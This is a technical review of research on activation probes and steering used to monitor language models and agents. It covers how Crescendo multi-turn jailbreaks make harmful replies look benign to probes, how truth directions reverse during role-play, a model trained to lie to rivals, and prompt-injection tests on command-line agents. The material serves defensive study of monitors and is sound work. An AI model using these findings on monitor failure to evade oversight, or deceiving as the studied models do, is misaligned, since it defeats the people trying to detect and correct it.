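Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, kept the text constant in a different way. They studied Crescendo, an attack that starts with innocent questions and escalates gradually. They had the model reread the final harmful reply from each conversation with different amounts of the preceding conversation. With $k=1$ the model saw only the last exchange, with $k=2$ the last two, and so on up to the full conversation. They always took activations from the tokens of that reply.

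They did this for five successful conversations and two versions of Llama-3-8B: the ordinary chat model and one with "circuit breakers", a form of fine-tuning that pushes the model's activations on harmful text at right angles to the original activations. For each version, the researchers trained a probe, a small neural network that classifies individual tokens from single-turn replies as harmful or benign. The probes used activations from layer 31 in the ordinary model and layer 20 in the other. They were 99.7% and 99.9% accurate on held-out tokens. These figures may overstate their accuracy, because the random split seems to have been over tokens, in which case tokens from one reply could appear in both the training and the test data.

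As $k$ grew, the probes tended to classify a smaller share of the final reply's tokens as harmful, usually with a sharp drop between one turn and two. With the full conversation in context, they classified the reply as more benign than harmful. The harmful share rose considerably when the researchers replaced the conversation with a direct request for the attacker's actual goal. So the same words look more benign internally when they follow a gradual conversation.

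Raising $k$ adds earlier turns in front of a fixed ending, and the researchers did not track readings from the first turn to the last, so this result doesn't quite show that the model represents the conversation as less and less harmful as it proceeds. The sharp drop between $k=1$ and $k=2$ may also simply reflect the added context. A last message that asks for "more detail" on some earlier steps makes little sense alone, but adding one turn makes it part of a normal exchange.

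Putting the whole conversation into one user message gave nearly identical readings, so the effect seems to come from the content rather than the division into turns. Blocking attention from the final reply to the model's earlier replies made the final reply look more harmful in some conversations but changed little in others. The model's earlier replies can therefore contribute to the benign reading, though the user's messages sometimes account for most of it.

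Length remains a possible explanation because the researchers did not test harmless filler of the same length. They also acknowledge that the probes may respond to some other difference between Crescendo conversations and the single-turn training data. The result is only suggestive, since there were five conversations and one broke the pattern at the second turn. It is consistent with how the circuit breakers performed in an earlier study, where unseen single-turn attacks succeeded against this model 3.8% of the time and automated Crescendo attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time.

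*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* found that attacks became easier to distinguish from benign conversations in later turns. This seems to be the opposite conclusion, but a single-turn probe can classify attacks as benign even when they are easy to distinguish from benign conversations. For example, if late attacks score 3 and benign conversations score 1, a probe with its boundary at 5 classifies every attack as benign, but the AUROC is 1.

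*Geometry* took its readings at the end of the attacker's message, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues took theirs from the reply. *Geometry* ran Crescendo and two other attacks on three models and compared several versions of the context. Its strongest results came from directions computed on multi-turn conversations. Removing the history generally lowered the AUROC. So did compressing the conversation into one message, which is hard to reconcile with the near-identical readings in Bullwinkel and colleagues' test. The harmless test topics in *Geometry* included Napoleon's invasion of Russia and the location of the Hollywood Walk of Fame, so part of the separation may reflect subject matter.

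### Path length

A detector can also ignore where the hidden state is and measure how far it has moved. Kulkarni (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Detection*, took one hidden state $v_t$ at the last token of the context after each user message, and added up the distances between consecutive states:

$$C_t=\sum_{i=2}^{t}\lVert v_i-v_{i-1}\rVert.$$

Path length is the total distance the activations move across turns. If they go from $(0,0)$ to $(3,4)$ and back, the net change is zero but the path length is 10. Kulkarni proposes that an attacker first builds trust, then steers the conversation and finally asks for something harmful, and that each change of phase shifts the activations. He calls the resulting long path "adversarial restlessness".

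Path length can never fall, so a conversation that becomes safe again keeps its earlier total. It also grows with the number of turns, so a harmless conversation that moves by 1 at each of ten steps has the same path length as the one above. Because the measure discards direction, changing the subject from tax returns to gardening may add as much to the total as turning towards harm.

The probe therefore combines path length with the full hidden state, the length of the latest move, the cosine between the last two states, the change in move length and the average move length. A set of 300 decision trees converts these inputs into a probability at each user turn, and a single turn above 0.5 flags the conversation. Kulkarni trained a separate probe for each of four models: Gemma 3 27B, Mistral 3.1 24B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3.1 70B.

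Most of the development used synthetic conversations. Another model, Qwen3-235B, wrote 1,125 for training and 797 for testing, and labelled each turn as benign, steering or adversarial. The harmless conversations deliberately covered topics similar to those in the attacks, such as network security. On Gemma, a probe that used only the current hidden state caught 76.2% of attacks. Adding the five movement measures raised this to 93.8%, with 3.5% of harmless conversations flagged by mistake.

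The probes were less reliable at detecting attacks early. They flagged only 22 to 26% of the original synthetic attacks before the first openly adversarial turn, but 66 to 83% when Kulkarni generated conversations with a longer steering phase.

### From synthetic to real conversations

Kulkarni tested the probes trained on synthetic data against LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between the public and various chatbots, and they wrongly flagged 97 to 99% of the harmless ones. He then retrained the probes on a mixture of the synthetic data, 1,200 of the real conversations and 300 from SafeDialBench, a set of multi-turn attacks. The false positive rate fell to between 2 and 4% on a mixed test set.

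| Training data | Test data | Attacks detected | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | Real | not given | 97–99% |
| All three sources | All three sources | 85–89% | 2–4% |
| All three sources | Real | 52–58% | 4.9–6.9% |
| All except real | Real | 100% | 100% |
| All except SafeDialBench | SafeDialBench | 0% | no harmless conversations |
| All except synthetic | Synthetic | 18–55% | 12–48% |

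The improvement comes from training on the kind of conversation that appears in the test. Whenever Kulkarni left a source out of training, the probe's performance on that source collapsed. It flagged every conversation from one source and none from another. Choosing the threshold more carefully would probably not have solved the problem, because adding real data also improved how well the probe ranked real conversations.

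The figure of 2 to 4% is itself doubtful. For Qwen, Kulkarni reports that the retrained probe flagged 2.0% of harmless synthetic conversations and 5.4% of harmless real ones. The test set has 200 harmless conversations of the first kind and 634 of the second, so the combined rate should be

$$\frac{200\times 0.020+634\times 0.054}{834}\approx 4.6\%,$$

but the paper gives 2.4%. The other three models show similar gaps. A reader interested in real users should rely on the real-conversation figures, which are still a huge improvement on 97 to 99%.

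Length may explain some of the original failure. Kulkarni's sample instructions for writing synthetic attacks specify 10 to 14 messages, about half of them from the user, while every real conversation had at least seven user messages. More turns mean a longer path and more chances to cross the threshold. Even after retraining, detection was only 31 to 42% for real conversations of 21 turns or more.

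Path length alone was also a poor detector, since a simple threshold on it caught 99 to 100% of attacks but flagged 29 to 62% of harmless conversations. Using all five movement measures without the hidden state gave a false positive rate of 57 to 74% on the mixed data. Movement seems to add information when combined with the hidden state, but much of the same movement also occurs in ordinary conversation. Kulkarni proposes subtracting the movement found in a harmless conversation on the same topic, but leaves this for future work.

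The comparison with text is more favourable to the probes. A classifier based on word counts, trained on the same data, caught 95.1% of attacks but also flagged 58.6% of harmless conversations. However, a word-count classifier is a weak text monitor. The labels for the real conversations came from a moderation tool that judged each message separately, so detection there means agreement with that tool. Many of those cases may not involve harm that builds up over several turns.

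The probes also did not transfer between models. Kulkarni trained probes on one model's movement measures and applied them to another's. The average F1 score, which combines detection with precision, was 50.4%, which he describes as near random. Retraining takes less than 30 seconds once the activations are stored, but an operator still needs labelled conversations for each model and each kind of use. *NeuroFilter* (2026), which aims to stop agents leaking private information, reports that single-turn probes don't carry over directly to multi-turn attacks. It uses the change in activations between turns instead.

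The model whose activations Kulkarni measured wrote none of the replies in his data. Qwen3-235B wrote both sides of the synthetic conversations, and other chatbots wrote the replies in the LMSYS data. The probes therefore measure how a model processes a conversation it didn't take part in. In a live conversation, the model's own replies would become part of its context, and the path of its activations might be different.

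## When a direction changes its meaning during a conversation

A falling projection on a refusal direction shows that the model is moving away from refusal only if the direction means the same thing at the tenth turn as at the first. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested that assumption for directions that represent whether an answer is factual or ethical. In some conversations, false answers ended up scoring higher than true ones on the factuality direction.

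### Yes/no questions and the margin score

The test requires questions with known answers, so the team had a language model write yes/no questions on each topic and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was correct. This makes "yes" and "no" correct equally often, so a general preference for one word can't be mistaken for knowledge. The team removed ambiguous questions by hand.

Generic questions are those whose answers no conversation should change, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum or whether the model is a large language model. Topic questions are about the subject of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective conscious experiences).

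The researchers gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", as though the model had already answered. They read the hidden state at the answer word, so they could score even the answer the model would not have chosen. They trained a linear probe on 90% of the generic questions to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. They then picked the layer where the probe did best on the remaining 10%, including when those questions came after the conversations under study. Choosing the layer this way should favour a stable direction. The main model was Gemma 3 27B.

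The margin score measures how well the direction separates the two kinds of answer:

$$\text{margin}=\sum_i\big[\phi(q_i,a_i^{+})-\phi(q_i,a_i^{-})\big],$$

where $\phi$ is the probe's value before the sigmoid, $a_i^{+}$ the correct answer to question $q_i$ and $a_i^{-}$ the wrong one. Here is an example with two invented questions and invented scores:

| Question | Score before the conversation (correct, wrong) | Difference | Score after it (correct, wrong) | Difference |
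|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do chakras show up on X-rays? (No) | 2.0, −1.0 | 3.0 | −1.0, 1.5 | −2.5 |
| Does the idea of chakras come from India? (Yes) | 1.5, −0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Margin | | 5.0 | | −2.0 |

The margin turns negative even though only one of the two questions has reversed. Like AUROC, the margin would not change if every score also fell by 3.

### Opposite day

The simplest test used a short script in which the user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. In the script, the model then gives false answers to two questions, including agreeing that the Earth is larger than the sun.

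Before the script, a factuality direction computed without any earlier conversation cleanly separated correct answers from wrong ones. The announcement weakened the separation, and the two examples reversed it. A direction for ethics, computed from yes/no questions about right and wrong, also reversed. The accuracy of the model's answers about general facts fell too, from 99.0% to 11.8%.

A fairly mundane explanation is that the probe was trained on ordinary chats, where the correct answer is also the answer the model is supposed to give, so it may have learned either property. Lampinen and colleagues therefore refitted the factuality direction with opposite-day versions of the generic questions in the training data, in which the model is supposed to avoid the correct answer. The probe then has to find a direction that tracks correctness in both settings.

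*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how complete this confusion can be. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. On ally prompts, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so training a probe on one label is identical to training it on the other. On rival prompts, the labels are opposites, so the same probe's AUROCs for the two labels must sum to 1.

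A Gemma-2-9B model had learned through rewards to lie to rivals. A probe trained on ally prompts had an AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rival prompts, so its scores were almost perfectly reversed. A probe trained on both kinds of prompt reached 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe had more training examples and may only have read a copy of the bit from the prompt. Still, the result shows that a reversed score is not evidence that the information has disappeared.

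### Two conversations that reversed the score

Lampinen and colleagues next applied the refitted direction to longer conversations. They replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written. One was a published conversation about a model's consciousness, and the other was a role play in which the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. After each turn, they added the test questions and measured the margin.

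The margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin for topic questions became negative in both conversations. Gemma's accuracy on the questions changed in a similar way:

| Questions | No earlier conversation | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Facts about the model | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
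| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not given |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not given | 0% |

Questions about the model's identity were meant to be generic, but accuracy on them fell considerably after a conversation in which the model claimed to be a god. This makes it hard to predict which questions a conversation will affect.

The consciousness questions are also a doubtful test of factuality, since they count the model's denial that it has experiences as correct, when whether it has them is contested. The chakras conversation is a clearer case. In the consciousness conversation, the scores of both right and wrong answers also moved somewhat towards the non-factual side. The margin can't capture this shift, but the shift would affect a monitor with a fixed boundary.

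The refitted direction reversed in much the same way as the original, and the result was similar across the later layers. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the direction measured obedience to an instruction to answer falsely. But the direction could still track whichever answer suits the character the model is playing, since the model's answers changed along with the scores.

### Roles, scripts and stories

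The topic questions reversed again when the team let Gemma write its own replies in the consciousness conversation, repeating the user's side with small changes to fit. This makes it a little less worrying that Kulkarni measured models on conversations they had not written, although it is only one comparison.

In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they are conscious, the scores for the consciousness questions began to swing back and forth after a few turns, depending on which side the model was playing. In another test, the team added a final exchange to the chakras conversation, in which the user announces an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin recovered substantially but did not become positive. The rapid swings fit the current-content hypothesis that a score follows the latest message, but the incomplete recovery suggests that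 the earlier turns still had some influence.

Lampinen and colleagues interpret these results as role-play, with the representations adapting to the part the model is playing. The effect was much weaker when the user asked for a story and the model wrote one in its reply. A story about a civilization inside the sun hardly changed the scores. A story about a conscious language model with Gemma's name changed them more, but still much less than the conversations did. The weaker effect supports their interpretation, but it could also arise because a story told in one reply has fewer turns than a conversation and may repeat the relevant claims less often.

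The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little reliable change, perhaps because it uses context less well. Qwen3 14B reproduced the opposite-day reversals, but it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly before any conversation, so there was no baseline for the longer tests. The evidence from long conversations therefore comes from one family of models and a few scripts.

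The main readings come after an answer is already in the context, so they cannot show what caused it. For a steering test, the team used generic questions to find another direction, at the token just before the answer, that predicts whether the correct answer is "yes". Without an earlier conversation, steering along this direction made the model say "yes" more often. After the chakras conversation, the same steering made it say "no" more often. On the consciousness questions, steering had the same effect with and without the conversation. To learn whether a risk score influences an agent's actions at a given step, researchers therefore need to test steering at that step, because a result from the first turn may not hold later.

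### Whether a better direction would stay stable

A better probe might avoid the problem. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested truth and deception probes on three models, including Gemma 3 27B, while the models played characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They placed true and false answers after the same character prompt, so the probes could not infer the label from the prompt. On Llama 3.3 70B, this lowered the AUROC of one existing probe from 0.901 to 0.328. Another test used answers that were either correct or in the requested format, but never both. All but one of the existing probes scored below chance, which suggests that they had partly learned to detect compliance with instructions.

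Von Klinski and colleagues built their own probe from simple facts plus questions where the system prompt demanded the wrong answer, much like the opposite-day refitting. It reached 0.976 on Llama with the shared character prompts and stayed at or above 0.900 on all three models. But that refitting did not prevent the reversal in Lampinen and colleagues' conversations. The difference may be due to the conversations, since von Klinski and colleagues used only single-turn prompts, or to their reading the token that ends the reply instead of the answer word. Running their probe on the chakras script would be a simple way to find out which of these matters.

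Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, also found more stability. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures and scored claims that are false today but that the figure would have believed, such as Darwin's belief that light travels through an invisible aether. Prompts and in-context examples changed what the model said but had little effect on its truth representation. The character had some influence, since the scores of these claims fell less than those of other false claims.

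The disagreement between Sturgeon and colleagues and Lampinen and colleagues more likely comes from what the examples were about than from who stated them. Sturgeon and colleagues used biographical facts as in-context examples, whereas in the chakras script the model's earlier replies had already promoted the ideas that the questions tested. Sturgeon and colleagues also placed the claims in the user's message, while Lampinen and colleagues used the model's own answers, but moving the claims into the model's replies did not significantly change the results.

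Directions also change in more ordinary contexts. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) measured the angle between a statement's truth vectors with and without a relevant passage in the prompt. The vectors were closest in the middle layers but never identical, and passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training changed the vectors' direction more than passages that agreed with it. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) found that probe scores often changed even when the added context should not have affected a statement's truth.

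### Two explanations for a falling risk score

Lampinen and colleagues showed that a direction can work well at the start of a conversation and give misleading readings later. If a risk score falls from 5 to 3 over ten turns, the situation may have become safer, or the relation between the score and risk may have changed. They studied factuality and ethics in role-play, without tools or tasks, so their results don't show that harm directions reverse in agents.

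Researchers can use labelled cases to distinguish between these explanations. At a given turn, they make two copies of the conversation and add a known harmful continuation to one copy and a known benign continuation to the other. They score both with the original probe, at the same kind of token as in the live conversation. They then discard the copies, so the live conversation is unaffected, and repeat the test with many continuations and conversations.

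If $\mu_{H,t}$ and $\mu_{B,t}$ are the average scores of harmful and benign cases at turn $t$, the live score $s_t$ can be placed between them:

$$\rho_t=\frac{s_t-\mu_{B,t}}{\mu_{H,t}-\mu_{B,t}}.$$

A value of 0 matches a typical benign case at that turn, and a value of 1 matches a typical harmful one. The numbers below are invented. The live score falls from 5 to 3 in every version of turn 10.

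| Turn | Harmful average | Benign average | Live score | $\rho_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 0.75 |
| 10, same relation to risk | 6 | 2 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 10, all scores 3 lower | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 10, direction reversed | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0.67 |

The conversation has become clearly safer only in the first version of turn 10. When all scores drop by 3, the live conversation looks as risky as a typical harmful case, although AUROC could be the same at both turns. When the direction reverses, the risk has hardly changed. If the two averages are nearly equal, $\rho_t$ becomes unstable and the score should not be used at that turn.

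Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, ran a similar check on probes for four states, such as happiness and focus, in eight models. Over ten-turn conversations, the probe scores changed significantly in 28 of the 32 combinations of model and state. They then had each model rewrite replies at 100 turns, for example as happily or as sadly as possible, and removed the instruction before scoring the rewrites. The replies meant to score higher did so in all 32 combinations, and the difference was significant in 31. So the probes still ranked replies correctly despite the drift, but this doesn't show that a fixed boundary would have worked.

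### Choosing the labelled cases

The labelled cases used to check a probe need to resemble the task at hand, so producing them takes a lot of work. In the chakras conversation, the factuality direction still worked on general science questions after it had failed on questions about chakras. Similarly, a probe could correctly classify a standard set of harmful requests, such as requests for bomb-making instructions, at every turn and still misclassify the deletion of audit records that the user has been discussing.

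Training a new probe at every turn can itself create apparent changes. Jayabahu compared 14 system prompts in Llama-3.1-8B. Probes refitted on ally cases for each prompt had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival cases, while a single fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one prompt, both probes classified every held-out ally case correctly, but on the rival cases the fixed probe scored 0.986 and the refitted probe 0.080. Fixed probes can also fail. When Jayabahu applied one to a task where the model had to infer the bit, its AUROC fell to 0.282, while a refitted probe reached 1.000. Reporting both is therefore useful, because the fixed probe shows whether an existing monitor still works and the refitted one shows whether the information can still be read.

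Later turns may also have too few labelled examples to train a classifier. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) trained a separate classifier for agreement at each turn of a discussion and found that the classifiers' directions became more alike as the discussion went on. For one model, Ministral, it had to stop after turn 4 because fewer than five examples of disagreement remained. Harmful cases could become just as scarce late in an agent's task, unless researchers construct them.

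Adding a labelled case can change what the probe measures, as Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge about their own questions. When Martorell and Bianchi asked a model to rate its state, the probe score typically differed by 3.1 standard deviations from the score after the user's ordinary next message. A neutral question about the length of the last reply changed the score just as much. For an agent, the labelled cases should therefore take the form the monitor normally reads, such as command output or a retrieved file, rather than questions from a user.

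## A risk probe at every step of a command-line agent

A direction taken from chat prompts can lose accuracy when tools appear, and its meaning can change as a conversation goes on. Training a probe on the agent's own steps avoids the first problem and may reduce the second. Luo and colleagues trained such a probe for command-line agents. They call their framework Agent MechSuits in one version of the paper and AgentLens in another.

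Of the benchmark's 194 tasks, 98 are malicious, such as gaining administrator rights or stealing data, and 96 are benign, such as inspecting files or debugging. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B attempted the tasks. At each step, the model wrote a short thought and one action, usually a shell command, which ran in an isolated container. The models always picked the most probable next token, so the same context led to the same action.

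The probe is linear, with weights $w$, and reads one middle layer at the end of the context before each action. Luo and colleagues trained one probe per model and used it unchanged at every step. They split the data by task, using 60% of tasks for training and the other 40% for testing.

### Accuracy against text-based judges

The error counts in the last two columns follow from the published accuracy and F1 scores. For Llama, these scores imply four errors in total, but those errors could be divided between the two columns in more than one way.

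| Model | Training steps (harmful) | Test steps (harmful) | Probe accuracy | Best text-based detector | Harmful steps missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 682 (355) | 469 (241) | 99.15% | 96.16% | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 328 (140) | 236 (78) | 97.46% | 94.92% | 1 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 146 (26) | 86 (14) | 95.35% | 89.53% | 1 | 3 |

The Gemma figure is not very impressive, since labelling every step benign would score 83.7%. The published accuracies also come from the layer that did best on the test tasks, which slightly favours the probe. For Qwen, four middle layers tied for the best score, so a lucky choice of layer is unlikely to have raised its accuracy much.

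The text-based detectors were large models acting as judges, such as Gemini 3 Pro, and dedicated safety tools, such as Llama Guard 4. Surprisingly, the probe did better than the judges, even though it used only the context and they could also read the action they were judging.

Part of the reason is that the probe had learned the labelling rules. Under those rules, a step counts as harmful if the current action directly performs, writes or triggers something unsafe. The judges received a short prompt asking whether the action "potentially violates" confidentiality, integrity or availability, which is a broader standard. Claude Opus 4.6 helped draft the labels under detailed instructions, but as a judge with the short prompt it agreed with the final labels on only 82.63% of Qwen's steps. AGrail, one of the safety tools, often raised false alarms over harmless log searches, file counts and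 deletions that the user requested.

A fairer baseline would be a text classifier trained on the same labelled steps. Without that comparison, the results don't show that the hidden states predict harm better than the transcript does.

### The steps left out of training

The training set includes every step from the benign tasks, labelled benign. From the malicious tasks, it includes only critical harmful actions, labelled harmful, and refusals, labelled benign. It omits routine steps in these tasks, such as listing a directory before an attack. Luo and colleagues explain in an appendix that labelling such steps harmful would confuse the aim of the task with the harm of the action, while labelling them benign would understate their part in the attack.

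This selection allows a shortcut. A probe could score well by recognising that the task is malicious and that the model isn't about to refuse, without tracking how close the agent is to doing harm. The Llama data show how far even half of this shortcut would go. The test trajectories contain 16 strong refusals. If those are the only benign test steps from malicious tasks, a detector that flagged every malicious task from start to finish would be right on

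$$\frac{469-16}{469}\approx 96.6\%$$

of the steps, slightly more than the best text-based judge. In Gemma, with 27 strong refusals, the same detector would reach only 68.6%. Gemma's probe raised just three false alarms, so it must have recognised at least 24 of those refusals. It therefore does more than identify malicious tasks, but the full shortcut, including refusal, would explain its accuracy.

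Luo and colleagues added benign steps that imitate the form of malicious commands, so that the probe couldn't use syntax as a shortcut. This makes the intent of the task more useful to the probe, because intent distinguishes two similar commands.

The missing steps would show what the probe has learned. Suppose a user asks an agent to steal the machine's passwords. The table shows the score each of three kinds of probe would give before each possible action.

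| Next action | In the training data? | Probe reads task and refusal | Probe reads the next action | Probe tracks rising risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the files | No | High | Low | Low |
| Create an empty script | No | High | Low | Medium |
| Write the theft into the script | Yes, as harmful | High | High | High |
| Refuse | Yes, as benign | Low | Low | Low |

All three agree on the last two rows, which are the kinds of step used for training, and differ only on the first two. The appendices discuss such preparatory steps but report scores only for those that come just before a harmful action.

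The labelling rules add some uncertainty because they mark harmless inspection as benign even in a malicious task. If the training data included inspection steps labelled this way, the shortcut would work less well. But the description of the training set mentions only harmful actions and refusals.

### Detecting harm one step ahead

In the lookahead test, Luo and colleagues applied the same probe one step before each critical harmful action to see whether it already flagged risk. They report accuracies of 92.31% for Llama and 96.77% for Qwen, so the probe flagged 12 of the 13 Llama cases and 30 of the 31 Qwen cases given in an appendix. They had no usable cases for Gemma.

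Because every one of these cases precedes harm, the accuracy is only the share of harmful outcomes that the probe flagged in advance, and a detector that always raised an alarm would score 100%. In the current-step test, the Qwen probe flagged only 5 of 158 benign steps, which gives some idea of the false alarm rate, but steps from benign tasks are easy negatives. A more informative test would use steps in malicious tasks where the agent explores the system and then refuses, fails or gives up. If the probe flagged those steps as often as the ones that precede harm, it would be detecting the malicious task instead of predicting the harmful action.

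The lookahead cases also help test the three explanations in the table. Luo and colleagues describe them as benign or preparatory steps followed by clear harm. The probe gave a harmful reading before 42 of the 44 steps, which counts against the idea that it reads only the next action. The other two explanations both predict high scores there, and choosing between them requires scores from earlier in the same trajectories.

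The comparison with judges is also hard to interpret. Under their prompt, the judges had to decide whether the current output directly indicated that the next action would do harm, and answer no if the evidence was insufficient. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 1 of the 13 Llama cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 11, one fewer than the probe. Because there were no negative cases, the comparison penalized cautious judges for missed cases but could not credit them for avoiding false alarms.

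Luo and colleagues call the lookahead results preliminary and attribute the small number of cases to small models often trying to complete an attack with a single command. Gemma in particular tended to make a harmful attempt at the first step and spend later steps repairing it. Across the training and test sets, Gemma supplied only 232 labelled steps, or about 1.2 per task if every task contributed, compared with 2.9 for Qwen and 5.9 for Llama. Risk had little time to develop in most of these trajectories.

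### Steering with ten dimensions

When the probe flags a step, the framework changes the model's hidden states before the model acts. For each dimension $k$ of the hidden state, the probe has a weight $W_{1,k}$ for the harmful class and $W_{0,k}$ for the benign class. Their difference $w_k=W_{1,k}-W_{0,k}$ is that dimension's weight in the single-score probe. The framework takes the ten dimensions with the largest $|w_k|$ and builds a vector $v$ with a 1 in each of those places and a 0 everywhere else. It then adds $\alpha v$ to the hidden state of every input token at the probe's layer.

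Taking absolute values discards the signs, so all ten dimensions move the same way even if the probe treats some as signs of harm and others as signs of safety. The probe's score before the sigmoid changes by

$$\alpha\sum_{k\in K} w_k,$$

where $K$ is the set of chosen dimensions. Suppose the weights are $(0.9,\,-0.8,\,-0.7,\,0.1)$ and the framework picks three dimensions. The vector is $(1,1,1,0)$, and the score falls by $0.6\alpha$, although the push on the first dimension raises it. A vector that respected the signs, $(-1,1,1,0)$, would lower the score by $2.4\alpha$. If the second weight were $0.8$ instead, the original vector would raise the score by $1.0\alpha$ and make the state look more harmful to the probe.

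The probe therefore doesn't determine whether to add or subtract the vector. Luo and colleagues tried both on several training examples and kept the sign that led to more refusals. The choice of dimensions is also somewhat arbitrary. A dimension with small activations needs a large weight to have the same influence as one with large activations. Gemma's probe also had a few thousand weights but only 146 training steps, so very different weights could have fitted the data equally well.

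Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, sets the strength $\alpha$. It proposes a value, scores the resulting action from 0 to 10 for safety ($s$) and usefulness ($u$), and tries again. The framework returns the action with the highest $0.6s+0.4u$, after about eight attempts on average.

The team tested this on the first harmful step of each malicious test task. They used GPT-4o to judge whether the agent still took a harmful action, which gives the attack success rate, and whether its output had become repetitive or stopped mid-sentence.

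| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Collapsed before | Collapsed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.80% | 16.70% | 2.38% | 28.30% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 91.30% | 4.35% | 4.35% | 13.04% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92.86% | 14.29% | 0.00% | 14.29% |
| Published average | 85.99% | 13.36% | 2.24% | 18.54% |

The published average after steering doesn't match the 11.78% average of the rows above it. The samples are also small, since the percentages are consistent with 42 steps for Llama, 23 for Qwen and 14 for Gemma. All of these steps were labeled harmful, but GPT-4o judged about a quarter of Llama's original actions safe, so the labels and GPT-4o's judgments were based on different standards.

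A collapsed output can count as safe, because the judge accepts any output that takes no concretely dangerous action. This could account for much of Llama's improvement but not all of it, since at least 55% of its steered outputs were safe and had not collapsed, compared with at most 26% before steering. The definition of collapse is also narrow, excluding incoherent text that neither repeats itself nor breaks off.

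### Random vectors also reduce harm

An appendix compares the default vector with several alternatives, including random ones, while keeping DeepSeek's search for the best strength.

| Vector | Attack success, Llama | Attack success, Qwen | Collapsed, Llama | Collapsed, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 73.80% | 91.30% | 2.38% | 4.35% |
| Ten largest probe weights (default) | 16.70% | 4.35% | 28.30% | 13.04% |
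| Five largest | 64.29% | 4.35% | 2.38% | 0.00% |
| Fifteen largest | 59.52% | 4.35% | 9.52% | 4.35% |
| Ten random dimensions | 26.19% | 26.09% | 14.29% | 4.35% |
| Random direction | 40.00% | 30.43% | 5.00% | 13.04% |
| All dimensions | 25.71% | 8.70% | 11.43% | 4.35% |

Ten random dimensions achieved about 83% of the default vector's reduction for Llama and 75% for Qwen. The probe's dimensions did better by about four steps out of 42 for Llama and five out of 23 for Qwen. On Llama, random dimensions did much better than the probe's top five or top fifteen, which would be odd if dimensions with large probe weights controlled harm.

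If the team built the vector in the last row in the same way, it adds the same number to every dimension and doesn't use the probe's ranking. It still cut attack success on Qwen to 8.70%, or two steps out of 23, compared with one step for the default.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that disturbing the hidden states in general contributes to the effect. Choosing among several actions probably contributes too. Suppose each of eight candidate actions independently had an 80% chance of being harmful. The chance that all eight were harmful would be $0.8^8\approx 17\%$, so a judge that always chose a safe action when one existed would reduce attack success from 80% to 17% without any useful steering vector. Real candidates vary less than this because they come from the same context. A direct control would be to randomly sample eight unsteered actions and let the same judge choose.

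The reverse-steering test doesn't have this problem, because Luo and colleagues fixed the strength in advance. At steps where a model had refused, they subtracted the vector instead of adding it. This turned all 16 Llama refusals into harmful actions, with one collapsed output, and did the same to 63% of the 27 Gemma refusals. They conclude that the ten dimensions causally affect safety.

The vector can undo a refusal. But every case began with a refusal, so any disturbance that changed the outcome could only make it worse. The test therefore needs a random vector of the same size for comparison. Even a successful comparison would only be evidence about pushing ten dimensions equally. To test the probe's own direction, researchers would need to steer along $w$ itself, with its signs, and check whether the agent's actions change with the score. The patching experiments with tools came closer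 because they changed the reading along the measured direction.

High probe accuracy is also a poor guide to where steering will work. In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this on attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention layer. Probes on 650 of Qwen3-8B's 1,152 heads perfectly classified whether a prompt contained an instruction to end with a fixed sentence, on 40 validation examples. Steering 48 of the best-scoring heads never made the model write the sentence. Cai and colleagues suggest that the probes had picked up superficial differences in wording.

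Luo and colleagues judged only the steered step, so their results don't show what the agent would do afterwards. In a different task, Cai and colleagues kept one steering vector active through whole conversations in which Qwen3-8B had to decide when to use tools. The share of conversations completed correctly rose from 8.33% to at most 10.50%.

### Danger that arrives in a tool result

In most of these malicious tasks, the user's opening request is harmful, so evidence of the risk is available to the probe from the first step. Prompt injection is a harder test because the user's request is benign and the instructions meant to redirect the agent are in a tool result. This is similar to the backup task in which the agent downloads a malicious script.

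Luo and colleagues ran this test on Qwen, reading the hidden state just after the injected text arrived. The probe did not reliably flag these states. They then applied the steering without waiting for the probe to flag a state, and attack success fell from 86.7% to 6.7% with no collapsed outputs. They describe this as a gap between detection and control. Random vectors also stopped many of Qwen's harmful actions in the main test, so the drop is only weak evidence about the probe's ten dimensions.

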